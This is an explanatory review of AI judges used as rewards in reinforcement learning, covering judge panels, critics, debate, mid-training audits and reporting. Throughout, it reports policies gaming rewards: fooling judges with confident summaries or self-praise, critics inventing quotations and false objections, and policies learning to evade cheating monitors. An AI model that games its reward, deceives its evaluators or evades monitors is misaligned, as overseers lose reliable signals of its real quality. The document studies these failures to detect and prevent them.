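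A more lenient jury seemed better, but Yue and Vance did not train a policy with it. It rejected only two of those answers from Qwen and four from Llama, while accepting no more wrong answers than single judges that rejected four to eight.

### Splitting the score into criteria

Scoring each criterion separately reduces noise but not a bias that affects every criterion. When one model checks the whole rubric, as in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the policy can learn to exploit such a bias.

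Testing on new questions doesn't settle whether a policy has exploited its judge. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) reports that the reward rose on held-out questions as well as on the training questions, which shows that the policy hadn't just memorised answers. But the same judge scored both sets, so a policy that learned to exploit a bias the judge applies to every question would score higher on both. The researchers had not yet measured the judge's agreement with people or with other judges.

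### A critic that looks for faults

A critic is a model that points out flaws in an answer before a judge scores it. It can give the judge evidence the judge would have missed, which a second judge can't do. Whether this helps depends on who decides if the critic is right.

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses an outside check to decide whether the critic is right. In one task, the policy writes a short biography, the critic names one fact that is probably false, and a program checks that fact against Wikipedia. If the fact is false, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0; otherwise the rewards are reversed. Both models train together, so the critic keeps looking for the policy's current mistakes. In effect, the policy's reward depends on its worst criterion, without anyone having to check every criterion.

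For eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B, the results were:

| Training method | Share of facts that were correct | Facts checked during training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 65.3% | None |
| Reward model | 72.3% | None |
| Checking every fact | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| Critic picks one fact to check | 88.9% | 76,800 |

Using the critic worked slightly better than checking every fact, but the more important result is that it needed 5.7 times fewer checks. The critic can't win by being persuasive, because the checking program ignores how it argues. The program's errors still affect the method, which works only for faults that something outside the two models can confirm. That rules out faults such as a story being dull, which no reference work can confirm.

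Debate is an alternative for tasks where no such check exists. In the debate training by Kenton and colleagues, one model writes a solution, then argues against it under a different prompt, and the judge reads both before deciding. The model's reward as critic is 1 minus its reward as solution writer. The judge stays fixed, and the training uses no answer key.

Peak accuracy was 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the answer key as the reward, so debate closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. Accuracy also stayed near its peak with debate, whereas with the judge alone it fell as the policy learned to fool the judge. This stability matters more than the higher peak, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training then.

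Debate can also give the policy a new way to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, the critic soon won almost every debate by writing longer arguments, which the judge favoured. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle mistakes. Even a critic told to be honest ended up quibbling over the wording of problems, because it was rewarded for winning. With a deliberately weakened judge, the critic invented quotations. In that setup, letting the solution writer reply helped the judge stay accurate for longer.

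Kenton and colleagues found that adding critics that stayed fixed while the policy trained worked no better than using the judge alone. They also cite an experiment by Wells and colleagues in which debate training improved accuracy but the critic increasingly misled the judge with false objections. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested debate without any training, on programming and logic problems. Adding a critic raised a measure of the judge's accuracy by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. All of this evidence comes from tasks with right answers. On matters of taste, a judge may find it harder to tell a fair criticism from one that is merely persuasive.

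### Which design suits which error

The table treats an error as shared if every judge on the panel makes it.

| Design | Random error | One judge's repeatable error | Shared error | Result in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated scores from one judge | Removes noise between calls | Leaves it | Leaves it | Policy fooled the judge |
| Average or majority of different models | Reduces it | Dilutes or outvotes it | Leaves it | Late collapse; shared blind spot remained |
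| Median or trimmed mean | Reduces it | Limits it | Leaves it | Apparently untested |
| Minimum or unanimity | Fewer false positives, more false negatives | Blocks overrating, keeps underrating | Leaves it | Minimum worked with reward models |
| Penalty for disagreement | Reduces it | Discourages overrating | Leaves it | Worked with reward models |
| Random draw of judges | Adds to it | Dilutes it | Leaves it | Apparently untested |
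| CARE | Reduces it | Reduces it | Reduces it if quality is the strongest shared factor | Apparently untested |
| Separate criteria, one judge | Reduces it | Leaves it | Leaves it | Policy exploited a weak judge |
| Critic with an outside check | Depends on the check | Avoids it | Avoids it, apart from the check's own errors | More accurate facts, fewer checks |
| Debate before a judge | Leaves some | Reduces it | May reduce it | Accuracy held up in maths |

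Averaging or a majority vote works best against random error. Taking the minimum score or penalizing disagreement works best when a fault makes only some of the judges overrate an answer, although the training evidence comes from small reward models, not prompted judges. For errors the judges share, I would rank a critic with an outside check first and debate second. No other method in the table has reduced shared error in training.

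Some of the sporting reforms also work for AI panels. Adding judges and splitting the score into parts reduce noise, as they do in skating. Trimming extreme scores has the same weakness as in skating when two judges lean the same way. Drawing judges at random is as poor a defence against bias as it was in skating, though it saves computing power. Like the skating union's corridor around the panel's average, a disagreement penalty misses any error that the whole panel makes.

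Ski jumping's practice of choosing judges by their record is the reform most worth copying. In Kohli's tests, the best single judge matched or beat all nine combined. A developer with a few hundred labelled answers may therefore gain more by using those answers to choose one judge than by paying for eight others.

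## How to check the judge while training runs

A developer who chooses a judge by testing it on labelled answers learns how well it scores what the policy writes before training. After a few hundred training steps, the policy writes differently, and the judge may make more mistakes on the new answers.

### Why the error rate moves

A judge's error rate can change during training even if the judge stays the same. Suppose it accepts 90% of bad answers that end with a confident summary and 4% of other bad answers. If 1% of bad answers have such a summary, the false positive rate is 4.9%. Training rewards the summary, so more answers include one. The false positive rate rises to 12.6% when 10% of bad answers have a summary, and to 47% when half do.

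Measured drift ranges from almost total to none. When Egashira and colleagues planted a fault that accepted approximate sums, the false positive rate reached nearly 100% by about step 50. In a run cited by Gupta and Joshi, which used the most common answer in each group as the answer key, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the reward kept rising. In the maths experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the correlation between a lone judge's verdicts and answer correctness fell steadily throughout training.

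The best counterexample is *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026). Its judge, with about 26 billion parameters, gives the probability that a maths answer is correct, and was calibrated on about 1,000 labelled answers. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained Qwen3-1.7B on the judge's scores for 100 steps and checked all 25,600 answers against the key. The gap between the scores and actual correctness stayed stable, and the policy's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, about the same as when the answer key supplied the reward (76.9%). But 100 steps is a short run, and the judge was far larger than the policy. When they trained only on problems the policy mostly failed, the judge gave answers an average probability of 28%, although only 17% were correct. Moving to harder questions partway through a run could therefore make a well-calibrated judge too lenient.

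A higher false positive rate doesn't always mean training is doing more damage. Suppose 500 of 1,000 answers are bad at the start, and the judge accepts 5% of the bad ones. Later only 100 of 1,000 are bad, and the judge accepts 15% of those. The rate has tripled, but the number of bad answers that earn a reward has fallen from 25 to 15.

In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained two chat models to refuse harmful requests and counted the harmful answers that Jev, a commercial safety judge, passed with high confidence. When the reward was Jev's probability, these answers fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of all answers to harmful requests in the main Llama run, though in most runs they became a larger share of the remaining harmful answers. When the reward was Jev's verdict rounded to 0 or 1, they rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in two runs. A standard safety benchmark improved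 with both kinds of reward, so it would not have shown the difference.

### Auditing current outputs

The most direct check is to compare the judge's scores on a sample of the policy's latest answers with scores from a more trusted source, such as an expert, an answer key or a stronger model.

Suppose the judge's false positive rate was 5% before training, and the developer wants to notice if it reaches 10%. Out of 200 bad answers, the judge would accept about 10 at the old rate and 20 at the new one. If the developer raises an alarm when the judge accepts 16 or more, they will detect the doubling 86% of the time and raise a false alarm about 4% of the time. This assumes the developer knows the starting rate exactly. If they estimate it from a sample too, each sample needs about 400 bad answers.

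A judge can make false positives only on bad answers, so the size of the audit depends on what share of answers are bad. If half are bad, finding 200 bad ones means auditing 400 answers. If one in ten is bad, it means auditing 2,000, so audits have to get larger as the policy improves.

Auditing only the answers that the judge accepted requires fewer checks. If half of all answers are bad and the judge accepts every good one, bad answers make up 4.8% of accepted answers at the old rate and 9.1% at the new one. Checking about 260 accepted answers distinguishes these two shares as reliably as checking the 400 above. However, the share of bad answers also changes when the policy gets better or worse, and an audit of accepted answers can't reveal good answers that the judge rejects.

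Repeated audits also raise the chance of at least one false alarm, to about 60% over a run with 20 audits. If the developer draws a second sample of 200 bad answers after every alarm, and acts only if that sample also reaches 16, the chance of acting on a false alarm during the run falls to about 4%. Each audit then catches a doubling 73% of the time, and later audits will usually catch a lasting rise that one audit misses.

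The trusted source is the most expensive part of checking the judge. If an expert needs five minutes per answer, one audit of 400 answers takes about 33 hours. Mahmoud and colleagues describe even their panel of three AI models as expensive.

A random sample can also miss an exploit while it is still rare. If one answer in 1,000 contains it, a sample of 400 has a 33% chance of including at least one. A developer can improve the odds by separately auditing some of the highest-scoring answers. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends watching for unusually high scores with little independent support, and tracking the spread of scores, the rejection rate and disagreement between judges. The three tracked measures need no labels, so a developer can compute them at every training step.

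### Training on some of the trusted scores

An audit only gives a warning, so Egashira and colleagues also tested a remedy, using a perfect checker as the reward on some training steps and the faulty one on the rest. With the faults that had caused a plateau, training was delayed but no longer plateaued when they used the perfect checker every tenth step. With a fault that had caused a collapse, the same frequency only slowed the collapse slightly, and preventing it required the perfect checker every second step.

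In most cases the policy kept producing the trigger, and the faulty checker's false positive rate still rose to 100%. Once the faulty checker passed every answer, its steps no longer changed the policy, which then learned only from the perfect checker.

The runs used 256 answers per step for 500 steps, so checking every tenth step requires 12,800 trusted scores, and checking every second step requires 64,000. Collecting that many is practical with an answer key but rarely with experts. Choosing the questions carefully may reduce the number needed. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment without a full answer key in which labeling 20% of the problems prevented a collapse when the researchers chose those problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

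### When the trusted source is wrong

If another AI model does the audit, it may share the judge's mistakes, as the gold-standard judge did when it praised refusals to write essays. The policy can learn to exploit these shared mistakes during training. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, penalised a policy whenever an AI judge flagged it for cheating on programming tasks. In three runs, the judge's accuracy fell by 43 points. Three other judges, not used in training, lost between 30 and 34 points on the same answers. An audit with any of them would have revealed a problem but missed much of the cheating.

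A reference model can also flag too many answers. Lee and colleagues had people check answers that Jev had confidently passed but a reference judge had flagged. They called only 13.3% of them harmful, so the reference judge had overstated the problem about sevenfold. Two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, made the opposite error, catching at most one of ten confidently passed answers that people judged harmful. The human labels were also unreliable, since the two annotators had a kappa of only 0.21 and did not both call any of the ten harmful.

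Using two reference judges helps when they make different mistakes. In one of Lee and colleagues' runs with an open safety model as the reward, the share of confidently passed harmful answers rose from 0.95% to 2.01% according to one reference judge but did not change according to the other. Most of the extra answers began with a refusal and then gave the harmful content. When two reference judges disagree like this, a small human audit of the disputed answers is probably more useful than a larger audit with either model.

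### Hidden items with known scores

A developer can hide answers that experts have already scored among the ordinary ones, as exam boards do with pre-marked essays. This costs very little once the labels exist. When Jev's maker released a new version, Lee and colleagues used it to rescore 4,324 test items for $0.14. The two versions agreed on 98.2% to 99.3% of items, depending on the dataset. The new version had nearly the same weakness as the old one, confidently passing 29 harmful answers compared with 30 before.

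Hidden items reveal changes to the judge, such as a new version, an edited prompt or a broken template, but not changes in the policy. An unchanged judge gives the old items the same scores even while the policy is learning to fool it. Adding the answers from each new audit to the set partly fixes this, because the set includes the policy's recent behavior. Developers can also use those answers to check whether an update to the judge fixed its latest mistakes.

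### Breakdowns by category

An overall score can hold steady while the policy loses the ability to answer questions on a whole subject, as when it stopped naming the capitals of former states. If a category makes up 2% of the questions, getting all of them wrong lowers overall accuracy by at most two points. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which average accuracy stayed level or rose even though the models could no longer solve 21.6% of the problems and had learned to solve only another 0.7%. Presumably the models had become more consistent on the problems they could still solve.

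Harm can also concentrate in one category of questions. When Lee and colleagues rounded the reward to 0 or 1, the rate of confidently passed harmful answers rose by 5.2 and 6.7 points on health questions, compared with 1.1 and 1.2 points elsewhere. The finding is tentative because they looked for this pattern only after the runs, and there was no significant change on health questions according to their second reference judge.

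Breaking an audit down by category takes many more labels. If 200 bad answers are split evenly among ten categories, each category has only 20. The judge would accept about one of those 20 at a 5% false positive rate and about two at 10%, which is too small a difference to detect. The refusal rate, average length and average score in each category can be tracked without labels, and they would have revealed the lost capitals. They won't reveal errors that leave all three unchanged, or errors confined to a category that nobody thought to record.

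### Limiting movement and stopping early

A penalty for moving away from the starting model adds little overhead and slows every kind of drift, but holds back good changes along with bad ones. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning failures, suggests a penalty weight of at least 0.001. If the reference model is meant to move, the guide suggests refreshing it about every 100 steps. Refreshing weakens the protection, since the policy can then drift any distance from the starting model in small stages. A penalty isn't reliable even with a fixed reference, since Wong and colleagues used one and their policies still learned to cheat.

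Stopping early works if the developer knows when to stop, but the training judge's score doesn't show when that is. In the runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, that score was highest at or near the final checkpoint, even for policies trained with the weak judge, which the reference panel had scored highest midway through training. *Rubric Dropout (2026)* found that hacking began late and that tracking quality during the run revealed declines that end-of-run scores missed.

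Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a stopping signal that needs no judge. They show the policy the rubric and have it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then measure how probable the policy finds each answer with and without the rubric in view:

gap = average log probability without the rubric − average log probability with it

If these averages are −1.2 and −0.9 per piece of text, the gap is −0.3. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to do what the rubric asks without seeing it. Across four runs, the gap's correlation with the reference panel's scores was 0.91 to 0.97, and it peaked within 100 steps of them. Each check requires 3,000 answers and no outside model. But the gap can't reveal a flaw in the rubric. With the strong judge, it kept closing until the end of training, even though judges who didn't see the rubric preferred the untrained medical model's answers.

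The score on an independent test can fall even when the judge is not at fault. *What Broke & Why* lists other causes, such as formatting prompts differently in training and testing, or training the policy to repeat text that a search tool returned. These take little effort to rule out before replacing a judge.

### Updating the judge

If the policy's answers have drifted from the kind the judge scores well, the developer can retrain the judge on the new answers. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) does this at every step. A rule-based checker picks one of the policy's correct answers, another model rewrites it so that it ends in a wrong answer, and the reward model is trained to score the original higher. The policy's accuracy fell from 58% to below 52% at around step 120 when the reward model was kept fixed, but held steady when it was updated.

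This method depends on a rule-based checker and an answer key. On a test set, 96% of the answers the checker accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63% of the correct answers. That is good enough for picking examples, since the method needs only one correct answer per question. However, the wrong examples are rewrites, so the reward model may not learn to spot the policy's own mistakes.

Retraining a judge on a known exploit can also leave it open to similar ones. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which certain short strings could fool the judge. Retraining it on those strings cut its false positives during policy training from an average of 655 per run to 42 and prevented all eight collapses. But a new search still found strings that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.

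Updating the judge doesn't remove the need for outside evidence. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that a system generating all its own rewards still needs human preference data. It also warns that a judge and policy that adapt to each other may settle into a form of reward hacking that is harder to detect.

Adding rules takes fewer resources than changing the judge. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a second model reads the answers that training is reinforcing, describes any new tricks, and adds each one to a list of behaviours to penalise. One model call per answer checks the whole list. This method can't catch a trick that the second model also mistakes for good work.

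### Reading the training logs

An AI agent can also search the logs for signs of hacking without changing the reward. Wang and colleagues tested such an agent on the six runs in which a policy had exploited a planted bias. The agent saw the prompts, answers, rubrics and judge's scores, but not the true reward or the bias. It compared early answers with late ones, formed a hypothesis about what had changed, counted how often the feature appeared, and narrowed down the step at which the count began rising sharply.

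Hacking was counted as starting at the first step where two measures both passed their thresholds: the gap between the biased and unbiased scores, and the share of high-scoring answers with the exploited feature. The reference step for checking the agent was the most common result from 12 pairs of thresholds. The agent's estimates were off by 20 steps on average and by 82 in the worst case. Simpler monitors that read each answer separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs, because self-praise in one answer looks harmless unless the reader can see that every answer now contains it.

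This check needs no labels, and it can describe a trick that nobody anticipated. But it finds the start of hacking by looking back from later answers, so the test doesn't show how soon the agent would raise an alarm during a run. All six runs contained hacking, so the test doesn't give a false alarm rate either. Every run used the same small policy and a judge with one planted bias, whereas a real judge has many biases.

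Policies can learn to evade such a detector if the reward penalises whatever it flags, as Wong and colleagues found in tests on programming, medical advice and biography writing. A detector's accuracy before training predicted little about how well it would work. Simulated detectors that were right only 70% of the time, but made purely random errors, did as well as or better than real ones with higher accuracy. More capable judges and easier training problems helped, but no method fully stopped the hacking without some loss of performance. It is therefore worth keeping at least one check out of the reward, so that the policy is never trained to pass it.

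### What to report about the judge

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol because published studies rarely describe a checker well enough for others to reproduce its errors. The table lists the items that matter most for an AI judge.

| What to report | Why |
| --- | --- |
| The judge's name, version and settings, and separately the model that graded the final tests | A different version or grader can change the results |
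| False positive and false negative rates on the policy's own answers, at the start and end of training, with margins of error | Rates from a fixed test set may not apply to the policy |
| Whether the errors are random or repeatable | Repeatable false positives can cause a collapse even at a low rate |
| Results of deliberate attempts to fool the judge, and how often its verdicts were unusable | Ordinary answers seldom reveal these weaknesses |
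| A trusted score beside the training score, for the best and final checkpoints and over several runs | The training score can rise while quality falls |
| Results for each category and question | Totals can hide a loss |
| Comparison runs with random rewards and with rewards for format alone, on more than one model family | Some models improve on some tests whatever the reward |
| The judge's verdicts and the code | Others can then check the error rates |

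Margins of error matter because audits are small. If a judge accepts 20 of 200 bad answers, its false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 15%. For a rubric judge, the report should also include the rubrics, prompts and rules for combining scores, since these are part of the reward.

Measurements at the start and end of training can miss a peak in the middle, so a developer should also publish the audits made during the run. For each audit, the developer should name the trusted source and report how often people agreed with it. Without this information, a reader can't tell whether the judge is reliable or the policy is exploiting errors in both the judge and the trusted source.
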